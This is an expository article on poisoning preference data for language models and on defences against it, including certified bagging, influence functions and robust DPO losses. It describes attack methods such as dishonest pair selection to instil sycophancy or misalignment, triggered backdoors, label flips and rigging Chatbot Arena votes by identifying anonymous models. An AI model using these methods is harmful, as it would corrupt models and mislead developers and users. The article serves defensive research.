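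Someone who dishonestly chooses which preference pairs to keep can change a language model without planting any. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a small language model to score about 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 preference dataset and kept 25,000. They chose pairs to pass on either sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, or more general misalignment. Every model they trained on the selected pairs with DPO showed more of the intended trait than models trained on a random selection. They shortened every response to 20 tokens, so the effect might differ with complete responses.

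The usual measures of poisoning don't capture this attack. No pairs are poisoned, so the poison count and poison rate are both zero, and an inspector who read every selected pair might find nothing wrong. The dishonest party also needs the pool to be much larger than the selected set. Here it kept about 3% of the pool, which left it far more freedom to choose pairs than keeping 90% would have.

### What carries over to preference pairs

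Only one experiment seems to have run a general selector on a poisoned preference dataset and then measured the attack's effect. Fu and colleagues poisoned UltraFeedback with a triggered attack, then used Superfilter, a selection method designed for supervised data, to keep the top 10% of pairs. The drop in helpfulness caused by the trigger shrank from 48 points to 8 on Llama-3-8B and from 50 points to 6 on Qwen-1.5-14B. The same attack on three other qualities also became much weaker.

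A random tenth of the data might have protected the model as well as the filter did, since it would have contained only about 310 of the 3,098 poisoned pairs. Fu and colleagues don't report how many poisoned pairs the filter kept or the result of a random cut. They trained for one pass over the data, so the filtered run also had only a tenth as many steps. A tenfold fall in exposure to the poison could explain much of the difference, even if the filter could not tell poisoned pairs from clean ones. The poisoned pairs also weren't designed to pass the filter.

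An attacker who can inject preference pairs should be able to repeat the success of crafted examples. Li and colleagues had to make a single response both attractive and harmful, but an attacker who writes a pair can also raise the margin by including a poor rejected response. Selectors that keep large-margin pairs favor much the same thing as quality selectors, so attacks on them would probably transfer between scorers. Attacks on selectors that keep pairs with margins near zero would probably transfer badly, as they did for uncertain images.

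An attacker who can only flip labels has little chance against a rule that keeps the highest-margin pairs, because the attacker's only choice is which pairs to flip. But poisoned pairs can also have correct labels. Jian and Yang compared their invisible image changes, which leave every label correct, with ordinary label flips at the same poison rates. On three tasks, attack success rates ranged from 66.5% to 98% with the image changes and from 64% to 98.5% with the flips. A selector that only looks for wrong labels would have no basis for rejecting the correctly labeled pairs. The image attack requires the model's parameters from before preference training, and unnoticeable changes are harder to make in text than in images.

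Selection could also be more dangerous with safety-oriented preference datasets, which contain many pairs that reward a refusal. These pairs oppose an attack on refusals much more directly than Li and colleagues' clean examples do, so a selector that dropped them and kept the poisoned pairs would remove the main obstacle to the attack. However, preference training has generally been harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, so the same 45% poison rate might do less damage.

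## Removing data as a defence

Removing data makes a model safer if it takes out a larger share of the poison than of the clean data. In image classification, one defence discards almost half of a poisoned training set, including nearly all the poison, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Another trains many models on small random subsets and combines their predictions by vote, which gives a mathematical guarantee but would take a great deal of computation for a language model. The evidence on preference pairs is more modest. Influence functions can pick out some biased labels if the developer has trusted data to compare them with, and several modified training losses limit the damage from label flips. The guarantees behind these losses weaken when a dataset shrinks but the number of flips stays the same.

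### Leaving out what the model learns first

Image classifiers usually learn a backdoor quickly because the poisoned images share a trigger and a label. A model soon becomes certain about these images but stays unsure about many clean ones for much longer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use this difference to choose a coreset, a part of a dataset that can train a model about as well as the whole. A common way to build a coreset is to keep the examples a model is least certain about, because it has the most to learn from them. This method tends to leave out poisoned images, although it wasn't designed for security.

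This tendency is too unreliable to serve as a defence on its own. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ordinary selectors on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, after blending a faint picture into 5% of them. Three selectors measured the model's uncertainty at a single point in training. Their coresets had poison rates below 5%, but the rates varied widely from run to run. When these selectors kept 40% of the data, the coreset usually still contained many poisoned images. The problem was worse when uncertainty was measured towards the end of training, by which time the model had become certain about most clean images too.

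The EL2N selector, which adds up the gap between the model's predictions and the labels over many passes, was steadier. Models trained on its coresets had an attack success rate of 2% to 6%. But it failed against WaNet, which slightly warps images instead of adding a picture to them. A selector based on geometric coverage was also unsuitable as a defence. It picks images so that every image in the dataset has a close neighbour in the coreset, which makes the coreset more likely to include images from the poisoned region.

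Zhao and Wressnegger's own method adds up uncertainty over many passes, so a single misleading measurement matters less. The score of an image $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = -\sum_{c} p_t(c\mid x)\,\log p_t(c\mid x)$$

where $p_t(c \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ after pass $t$. The entropy $H_t$ is highest when the model spread its probability evenly over the classes, and $\tilde H_t$ is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each pass. After ten warm-up passes, the method makes 40 more. In each one it also trains the model to be less certain about images it already finds uncertain, which widens the gap between clean and poisoned images. It then keeps the highest-scoring images and trains a new model on them from scratch.

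Against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the method kept 54% to 58% of the data, and at most 0.54% of what it kept was poisoned. Attack success fell from at least 95% to an average of 1.8%, while accuracy stayed at 94.4%. In the worst case, about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images survived and the attack worked 5.7% of the time. Selecting the data and training on it took about as long as ordinary training on all the data.

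The defence left a larger share of poisoned images when the attacker started from an already reduced dataset. The attacker selected the most informative half of CIFAR-10, poisoned it and released it as the whole training set. This half had few redundant images, so the defence could safely discard less. It kept about 76% of the images, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Attack success was still only 1% to 4%, compared with 72% to 98% without the defence. But with WaNet, 1.4% of the kept images were poisoned, about seven times the share when the defence started from the full dataset.

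An attacker who knows about the defence can make the poison harder to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tried this by giving random labels to half of the poisoned images. With the defence in place, attack success rose to between 9% and 30%, depending on the attack. The random labels also weakened the attacks, which succeeded only 33% to 79% of the time without any defence. Even so, a backdoor that works 30% of the time against the defence is a serious failure.

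Selecting uncertain examples can concentrate poison or remove it, depending on whether the model has already trained on the poison. The uncertainty-based selectors of Zhi and colleagues concentrated it because they scored the images before the classifier had trained on them. Zhao and Wressnegger's model trains on the poison first, so its uncertainty about the poisoned examples is low and the selection removes them.

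For preference pairs, the main doubt is whether the model learns the poison fast enough for the defence to detect it. The defence tracks training over 50 passes, while preference training often uses one to five. The 212 selected flips that planted a backdoor in Llama 2 had almost no effect after two passes. A low poison rate adds to the problem because the model learns the backdoor more slowly. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the defence missed slightly more of the poison, though attack success stayed below 5%. Many preference attacks poison less than 1% of the data.

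The test closest to language-model training used BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 5 warm-up passes and 10 selection passes, the defence limited the attack success rate to 4.9% for a rare-word trigger and 12.7% for a trigger based on sentence structure.

A selector that removes backdoors can still keep ordinary label flips. EL2N gives a high score to any example whose label differs from the model's prediction, so it would tend to keep a mislabeled preference pair that has no trigger. Keeping large-margin pairs removes such flips but retains a backdoor that the scorer has already learned. To defend against both, a developer would have to discard pairs whose labels strongly conflict with an outside scorer's preferences, as well as pairs that the model learns suspiciously fast. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

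### Many small subsets and a vote

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) trains many models on random subsets of the data and outputs the answer that most of them give. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging protects a classifier against any attack below a certain size, regardless of what the poison looks like or what type of model the developer trains.

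Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 50,000 training examples, and each model trains on 500 random draws from the whole set. One draw is clean with a probability of 99.8%, so all 500 are clean with a probability of

$$\left(1-\frac{100}{50{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.37$$

About 37% of the models are trained on no poisoned examples. The other 63% are trained on at least one, and the proof makes the worst-case assumption that one is enough to give the attacker that model's vote. The attacker could then control a majority, so subsets of 500 give no guarantee against 100 poisoned examples, even if models trained on clean data would all agree.

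The remedy is to use smaller subsets. Let $Q$ be the number of altered examples, $n$ the size of the dataset, $k$ the size of each subset, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the shares of votes for the most and second most popular answers. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the winner is safe if

$$p_1 - p_2 \;>\; 2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{Q}{n}\right)^{k}\right]$$

The bracketed term is the share of subsets that contain poison. The factor of 2 is needed because each model trained on one of those subsets can switch its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. If the condition holds for the developer's dataset, no change to $Q$ examples can alter the answer, so the clean version of the dataset would have produced the same answer. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the condition gives the following limits.

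| Subset size | Subsets free of poison, with 100 poisoned examples | Lead needed to withstand 100 | Most poison tolerated if the vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 19 points | 688 |
| 100 | 82% | 36 points | 345 |
| 346 | 50% | nearly 100 points | 100 |
| 500 | 37% | impossible | 69 |
| 2,000 | 2% | impossible | 17 |

The guarantee depends on a vote among many models, each trained on a random subset of 100 examples. A single model would still have an 18% chance of being trained on poison, and the guarantee would not cover it. Among many models, about 18% are trained on poison, but they cannot change the result if the winner's lead is large enough. In practice, the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

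Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models to recognise handwritten digits, each on 100 examples, and had them vote on each test image. For 91.1% of test images, the vote was correct and provably unaffected by any 100 changes to the training set, including additions and deletions. They proved that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the models.

Small subsets are safe only if they come from a large pool. The condition depends on $Q/n$, so for a given subset size, the number of poisoned examples the defence tolerates is proportional to the size of the pool. With subsets of 100 and a unanimous vote, the pool of 60,000 preference pairs used as an example throughout could withstand up to 414 altered pairs, so 300 would be harmless. A random 6,000 could withstand 41, which is enough for the 30 or so it would contain. A selected 6,000 that still contained all 300 would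 exceed that limit and have no guarantee. This proportional limit has the same form as the one Wang, Levine and Feizi conjectured for every possible defence.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the proof to other ways of drawing subsets, such as drawing without replacement. The choice of method hardly affects the guarantee when the dataset and subsets are large. They also note that very small subsets often contain too many examples of one class, and each model then tends to predict the most frequent class in its own subset. This splits the votes and shrinks the winning class's lead. They counter this by rebalancing the classes during training.

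The framework also lets a developer use data known to be clean. Each model trains on all the clean examples plus a random subset of the suspect ones, and only the suspect examples count in the calculation. This would suit a developer who has some carefully checked preference pairs and buys the rest from a vendor, because the models would no longer have to learn everything from a hundred examples.

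For language models, using an ensemble would increase the compute needed for answering far more than the compute needed for training. A thousand models trained on 500 examples each process 500,000 examples per pass, ten times as many as one model trained on all 50,000. Every answer requires running a thousand models instead of one. Open-ended answers also have no obvious majority, since two language models rarely write the same response.

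Voting suits reward models better because a comparison between two responses has only two outcomes. But withstanding 300 altered pairs in a pool of 60,000 would require training each reward model on at most 138 pairs, and models trained on so few would probably be poor and often disagree. If each model trained on 2,000 pairs, the number Deng and colleagues used for their small scorer, the guarantee would cover at most 20 altered pairs. It would also apply only to the ensemble's comparisons, not to a language model later trained on its scores.

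The assumption that one poisoned example is enough to compromise a model looks much too pessimistic for language models, where backdoors have needed dozens or hundreds. If 100 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random subset of 500 contains one on average and would almost never contain 20. Models trained on such subsets would probably resist the attack even when the proof can't guarantee it. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that nothing limits how much one example can change a neural network, and that one example can greatly affect even simple models. A less pessimistic guarantee would require proof that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned pairs, and no such proof exists for real language models.

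### Finding biased labels with influence functions

A developer can also search for the bad labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's collection in which they had deliberately flipped some labels. In one version they flipped 6.6% of the labels, about 980, so that the longer response became the chosen one. In another they flipped 4.2%, about 630, to favour the more sycophantic response. The length version closely resembles the answer-lengthening attack that Kusaka and colleagues studied.

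Min and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the altered data, then used the influence formula to estimate how much each training pair raised the loss on a trusted validation set. In a random draw of one flipped and one unflipped pair, the flipped pair scored higher 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%. Using the influence scores, they also found more of the flips than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

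A figure of 80% is still too low for automatic removal to clean a dataset. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs are normally distributed with equal spread, discarding the highest-scoring tenth of pairs would remove about 41% of the length flips. The flip rate would fall from 6.6% to about 4.3%, which would weaken many attacks but probably not stop them.

The scores are more useful for deciding which pairs people should check. Min and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's original labels, without planting any flips, and asked people to review the 100 most suspicious pairs. The reviewers judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random hundred. They judged another 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties, so discarding or reversing all 100 would have removed or corrupted many good labels.

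The main weakness is that the method needs a trusted validation set that reveals the problem. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and short. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With validation pairs from a different collection, the 80% figure fell to 62%. A developer must also suspect a particular bias before building a set that exposes it, and a hidden trigger is unlikely to appear in any of the validation pairs.

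Checking for several suspected attacks takes fairly little extra computing time, though. Computing and compressing a gradient for every training pair took about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, but the influence calculation then took only a minute and a half. A developer could therefore reuse the stored gradients and build a separate set of 50 trusted pairs for each plausible attack, although this would not help against an attack nobody had thought of.

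### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can keep every pair and change the loss instead. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction $\delta_i$ to the margin $m_i$ of each pair and penalise its size, so that the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

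The correction can absorb a label that contradicts the rest of the data, and the penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps most corrections at zero. The best correction has a simple form, $\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i,\ 0\}$. Substituting it back shows that a pair's weight in training changes from $\sigma(-m_i)$ to

$$\min\{\sigma(-m_i),\ \lambda\}$$

The method caps the weight of every pair at $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a wrong label with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.88. The weight stays at the cap however wrong the label looks. Fujisawa and colleagues propose an alternative loss under which the weight falls back towards zero, so flipped labels are nearly harmless when the model is confident they are wrong. But such a loss also gives almost no weight to honest labels on pairs the model has badly misjudged.

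Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the learned rewards for a simplified case with a finite list of prompts and responses. Up to constant factors, the squared error is at most

$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{d}{n}$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $n$ the number of pairs and $d$ the number of prompt-response combinations. The error disappears in a growing dataset only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset itself. At a constant flip rate, some error always remains.

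The constants make the guarantee weak at realistic flip rates. In the full theorem, the factor in front of $s/n$ is at least 256. With 0.5% of labels flipped, the bound therefore allows a typical error of at least 1.1 in the reward gap between two responses, even with unlimited data. For a gap of 2, that would be an error of more than half.

In experiments with Llama 2, the method did better than the bound suggests. Bukharin and colleagues trained models on two datasets with their original labels, then measured how often each model beat the version from before preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.1% with the method on Anthropic's dialogues, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. They used only 800 test prompts for each dataset, so chance could account for part of these gains. The method also beat DPO when they flipped labels at random.

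They compared the new loss with a method that removes data. This method trained a DPO model on all the pairs, discarded those with the smallest margins and trained again on the rest, which doubled the computation. Its win rate was 62.6% on summaries, slightly above that of the new loss, but 55.1% on dialogues, well below ordinary DPO. This may be because the summaries contained more wrong labels. The new loss applied a correction to 10.8% of the summary pairs but only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs, so the removal method may have discarded mostly good data from the dialogues.

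Deliberately chosen flips are a harder test than random ones, and Bukharin and colleagues tried them only on simulated robots, flipping the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. With a quarter of the labels flipped, robots trained with the ordinary loss achieved 8% to 21% of the performance they would have reached with the true reward. The new loss raised this to between 16% and 26%, which is still too low to count as a working defence.

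*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) covers a stronger attacker, who can change the responses as well as the labels in a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. Its method fits a reward model, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of pairs to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, and repeats. These are the pairs with the lowest margins, so the method is a form of large-margin selection that removes only as many pairs as the attacker may have corrupted. The more general versions then train the final model to perform well under the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data.

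The guarantee limits how much true reward the final model loses, and it depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. If the data vary in every relevant direction, the limit is nearly proportional to the corruption rate $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At a corruption rate of 0.5%, these three quantities are 0.005, 0.07 and 0.27, so poor coverage makes the guarantee much weaker. The number of pairs doesn't appear in these bounds, but a selector that removed whole subjects could reduce coverage and weaken the guarantee even if the corruption rate stayed the same.

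Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer knows $\varepsilon$. Like any large-margin selection, their method can also miss backdoors.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't involve identifying flipped pairs. In log-linear DPO, flipping a pair shifts the summed gradient by a fixed amount, which the developer can calculate in advance without knowing whether the label is correct. If the attacker can flip at most $M$ labels, the defence removes the $M$ pairs whose flips would do the most damage. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

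Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest of these possible shifts and $n$ the number of pairs. Compared with training on the full clean data, the average gradient then changes by at most

$$\frac{M s_{(M+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{(j)}}{n} \;+\; \frac{M s_{(M+1)}}{n-M}$$

The first part of the bound is the harm from discarding good pairs, and the second is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. Both grow with the flip rate. For ordinary DPO without a defence, the corresponding bound is the sum of the $M$ largest shifts divided by $n$, which is already contained in the first part. So the bound for trimming limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming reduces it. In practice, the harm from trimming can be much smaller than the bound, because the remaining pairs may contain much the same information as the discarded ones.

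The table shows what happens to the three guarantees if a developer cuts the pool to a tenth, assuming that coverage stays the same.

| Guarantee | Random tenth of the pool | A tenth that keeps every flip |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, error from flips | About the same | 10 times as large |
| Bukharin and colleagues, error from limited data | 10 times as large | 10 times as large |
| Mandal and colleagues, lost reward | About the same | 1.8 to 10 times as large |
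| Yang and colleagues, change in the gradient | About the same | Up to about 10 times as large |

Trimming works better when the attacker flips the pairs that trimming removes. Yang and colleagues trained policies on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest possible shifts, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. The gain was much smaller against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular target. In that case, adding trimming to a penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

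The developer also has to guess the attacker's limit. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence removes more good pairs than necessary. Trimming tends to remove pairs whose two responses differ a lot, and these are often the most informative.

The most serious objection is that attacks on preference data rarely need to flip 30% of the labels. In tests on three collections, combining trimming with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30%, but with fewer flips the defence could change the model more than the attack did. The backdoors that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted needed only 0.5% to 5% of the pairs. At those rates, trimming might do more harm than leaving the poisoned pairs in, at least when measured by the average change in the model's answers. A dangerous backdoor may barely change that average, though,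 and none of these three guarantees measures how a model responds to a trigger.

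## What real preference collections show

Ordinary labels in public preference collections are so often wrong or disputed that a few hundred malicious ones would be hard to find. Rankings built from such labels can also depend on very few of them. In one public collection, removing two of 57,477 votes changes which language model comes first. In a smaller collection of about 3,400 votes, the same method had to remove 92 to change the top model.

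### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a website where users write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. It ranks the models with a version of Bradley-Terry that assigns a score to each model instead of each response.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order at the top. They couldn't test every set, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. Instead they used influence functions to estimate how much each vote adds to the leader's advantage over a rival, removed the votes that add most, and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation is exact, so every change they report is real. The search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so the true minimum may sometimes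 be lower.

As in preference training, the most surprising results carry the most weight. If a model with a 90% chance of winning loses, the vote lowers its score nine times as strongly as a win would have raised it. Removing two such votes made the two GPT-4 previews at the top of the ranking swap places. In both votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming projects. When Huang and colleagues showed the responses to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's higher both times.

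Flipping the two labels would have moved the scores slightly further than removing them, because it would have given the model two more wins as well as erasing two losses. An attacker who could flip labels would therefore have needed to flip at most two.

Removing votes at random has far less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the leader changed in only 23 of 100 runs.

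### Why the smaller collection is harder to overturn

MT-Bench, the smaller collection, compares six models on 80 questions designed to reveal differences in skills such as reasoning and mathematics. Its 58 labellers were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues also tested collections judged by AI and, for comparison, data from two sports.

| Collection | Votes or games | Removals that changed the leader | Share removed |
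|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The share of votes needed to overturn a ranking depends mainly on how far apart the top competitors are. Size alone doesn't make a ranking robust. If a collection grows tenfold and the win rates stay the same, overturning the same lead takes ten times as many votes, which is the same share as before.

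Huang and colleagues tested this by removing every comparison that involved Chatbot Arena's second-ranked model, which left the leader with a more distant rival. Changing the leader then took 38 votes. When they also removed the models ranked third to fifth, it took 63.

They suggest that MT-Bench also benefits from expert labellers and carefully written questions. The labellers can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench's ranking was nearly as robust with an AI judge, while Chatbot Arena's ranking was very fragile with one. The questions and the performance gaps between MT-Bench's six models probably matter more, but nobody has varied them separately.

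These results are weak evidence about how easily a few pairs could change a trained language model. A ranking has one parameter per model, and every vote on a model changes its parameter, whatever the prompt was about. Two models with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks after a small change in either score. A language model has billions of parameters, and a pair about Python packages probably affects its answers to similar prompts far more than its other answers. The smallest successful attack on preference training described earlier needed about 90 flips. The closest parallel to the ranking results is a reward model that gives two responses almost the same score, since a few pairs could reverse their order.

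### Adding votes to a leaderboard

An outsider can add votes to Chatbot Arena but can't remove them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker can target a particular model even though the models are anonymous. The attacker trains a simple classifier to recognise the model from the words in its responses, then votes for or against it whenever it appears. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

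In simulations on past votes, about 700 rigged votes moved the second-placed model to first. But the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because that model seldom came up. The same simulations show how a longer voting record protects a model. The table gives the number of hostile votes that pushed each of the top three models down to fourth place.

| Starting rank | Votes already recorded for the model | Hostile votes needed | Hostile votes as a share of the record |
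|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,514 | 1,315 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 20,071 | 1,230 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 77,509 | 3,125 | 4.0% |

The third-placed model had the shortest distance to fall but needed the largest number of hostile votes, because it had about four to five times as many votes on record as the other two. This supports the expectation that an attacker needs to add less data if the dataset has already shrunk. The pattern applies to a ranking, where honest votes directly oppose hostile ones, so it is more relevant to attacks on everyday answers than to backdoors.

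Attackers can be more efficient by voting in every comparison. Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. In one simulation with about 27,000 new votes, a small model rose 15 places with rigging and one place without it.

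These votes can also end up in training data. The Chatbot Arena project has published collections of its comparisons, including prompts, responses and votes, and anyone can use them as preference pairs. A rigged vote for the worse response would become a mislabeled pair.

### How often ordinary labels are wrong

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to check the labels in five public preference collections. In four of them, the model gave the rejected response the higher score in 20% to 30% of pairs. This happened less often in the fifth, a collection of code in which the rejected versions contain deliberately inserted bugs.

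One of the four, UltraFeedback, bases its labels on GPT-4's scores. Djuhera and colleagues cite only 59% to 68% agreement with human judgements. GPT-4 often gave two responses the same score, in which case the choice between them could be arbitrary.

A label that the reward model disagrees with may still be correct, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose it disagrees with 25% of the labels and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes. If the reward model is always right, 25% of the labels are wrong. If it is wrong about 15% of pairs, about 14% of the labels are wrong, and if it is wrong about 25%, none are. The 14% figure is plausible, because human reviewers in the earlier test of influence functions judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs in Anthropic's collection to be mislabeled.

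Ordinary disputes on this scale make an attack hard to notice. If a quarter of the pairs in a pool of 60,000 are disputed, about 15,000 have negative margins before any attack. If an attacker adds 300 flips, a selector that discards every disputed pair would probably remove most of them. But a check of 100 discarded pairs would find only about two flips, so the developer might never realise that there had been an attack.

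The same disputes limit how strongly a small-margin selector favours planted flips. If it keeps the 6,000 pairs with the lowest margins, ordinary disputed pairs could fill the whole training set, so a typical flip might not be selected. Only flips of pairs with very large original margins would still rank among the lowest.

Developers have a reason to remove disputed pairs even if they aren't worried about attacks. When Djuhera and colleagues removed them, the average score over 14 benchmarks rose for all five collections and both models they tested. The gains were modest, with Llama 3.1's average on UltraFeedback, for example, rising from 51.4 to 52.9. Reward models tolerate scattered mistakes fairly well, so a developer who cares only about average performance may not bother to remove disputed pairs.

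### How UltraMix combines and cuts public collections

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five collections, about 440,000 pairs, and reduced them to a set of 190,000 pairs called UltraMix. Llama 3.1 averaged 56.0 on the benchmarks when trained on UltraMix and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO. TuluDPO was the best of the original collections and also the largest, with 272,898 pairs.

They first kept pairs whose prompts were clear, well written and not trivially easy, and whose labels agreed with the reward model. They then kept only pairs whose chosen response scored well, with a stricter limit for code, and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs but too few examples of some tasks, so they added about 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information, for which they accepted slightly worse prompts.

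The collections had already gone through rounds of merging. TuluDPO combines more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback and WildChat, a set of conversations between ChatGPT and its users. UltraFeedback takes its prompts from older public datasets. HelpSteer, the smallest of the five, draws mostly on ShareGPT, a site where people shared their own conversations with ChatGPT.

Users could therefore have contributed to UltraMix through the prompts in WildChat and ShareGPT, labellers through the ratings that more than 1,000 people gave HelpSteer's responses, and uploaders through any of the datasets merged to build it.

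Like other selectors that favour large margins, UltraMix's rules would probably remove most confident flips but keep well-written injected pairs. Djuhera and colleagues didn't poison any data, so this is a prediction based on the rules.

Removing duplicates could help an attacker. When several pairs share a prompt, the published procedure keeps the one whose chosen response has the highest reward. An attacker could copy a popular prompt and attach a chosen response with a higher reward, and the procedure would then remove the honest pair and keep the poisoned one. This would mostly help attacks on answers to ordinary prompts, because a backdoor's trigger changes the prompt, so the poisoned pair would no longer count as a duplicate.

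Merging datasets can lower the poison rate without lowering the poison count. Suppose 300 of HelpSteer's 10,681 pairs, or 2.8%, were poisoned. UltraMix contains about 3,300 pairs from HelpSteer. If these included all 300 poisoned pairs, 9% of the HelpSteer pairs in UltraMix would be poisoned, but only 0.16% of UltraMix as a whole. The lower rate would probably weaken an attack on everyday answers more than it would weaken a backdoor.

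The selector also isn't independent of the data it scores, because its reward model was trained on several preference collections, including UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues compared its scores for two of the collections with another reward model's and found broadly similar patterns. This is some reassurance about overall quality, but a backdoor could affect too few pairs to change the pattern.

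### What is known about real attacks

All the poisoned preference pairs described so far came from researchers' own experiments, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. There are financial motives for trying. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), investors valued the model evaluation platform Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and it sells model developers analyses based on its users' feedback. People can also bet on Arena scores through a prediction market, listed in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, that pays out according to whether any model reaches a given score by the end of 2026.

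In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This makes a crude, large attack before that date less likely, because tens of thousands of prompts from a few accounts should have attracted attention. A small attack could have gone unnoticed, since a malicious vote looks the same as an eccentric one, and the statement doesn't cover the period since then.

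Developers can also distort a ranking without casting false votes. According to a study of more than 2 million comparisons, reported by The Decoder, the platform's practices favour large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The platform disputes this.

Attacks on the preference data of deployed models would be even harder to detect from outside. Most leading developers don't publish their preference pairs, and a backdoor may never appear in ordinary use. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be poor evidence that no attack had succeeded. It would be better evidence that no attack had greatly changed everyday answers, because millions of users might notice, although they could easily mistake such changes for ordinary training errors. Developers do train some deployed models on user feedback, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update.

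A suspected attack would also be hard to investigate, because 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, which combines datasets without detailed records for individual pairs.
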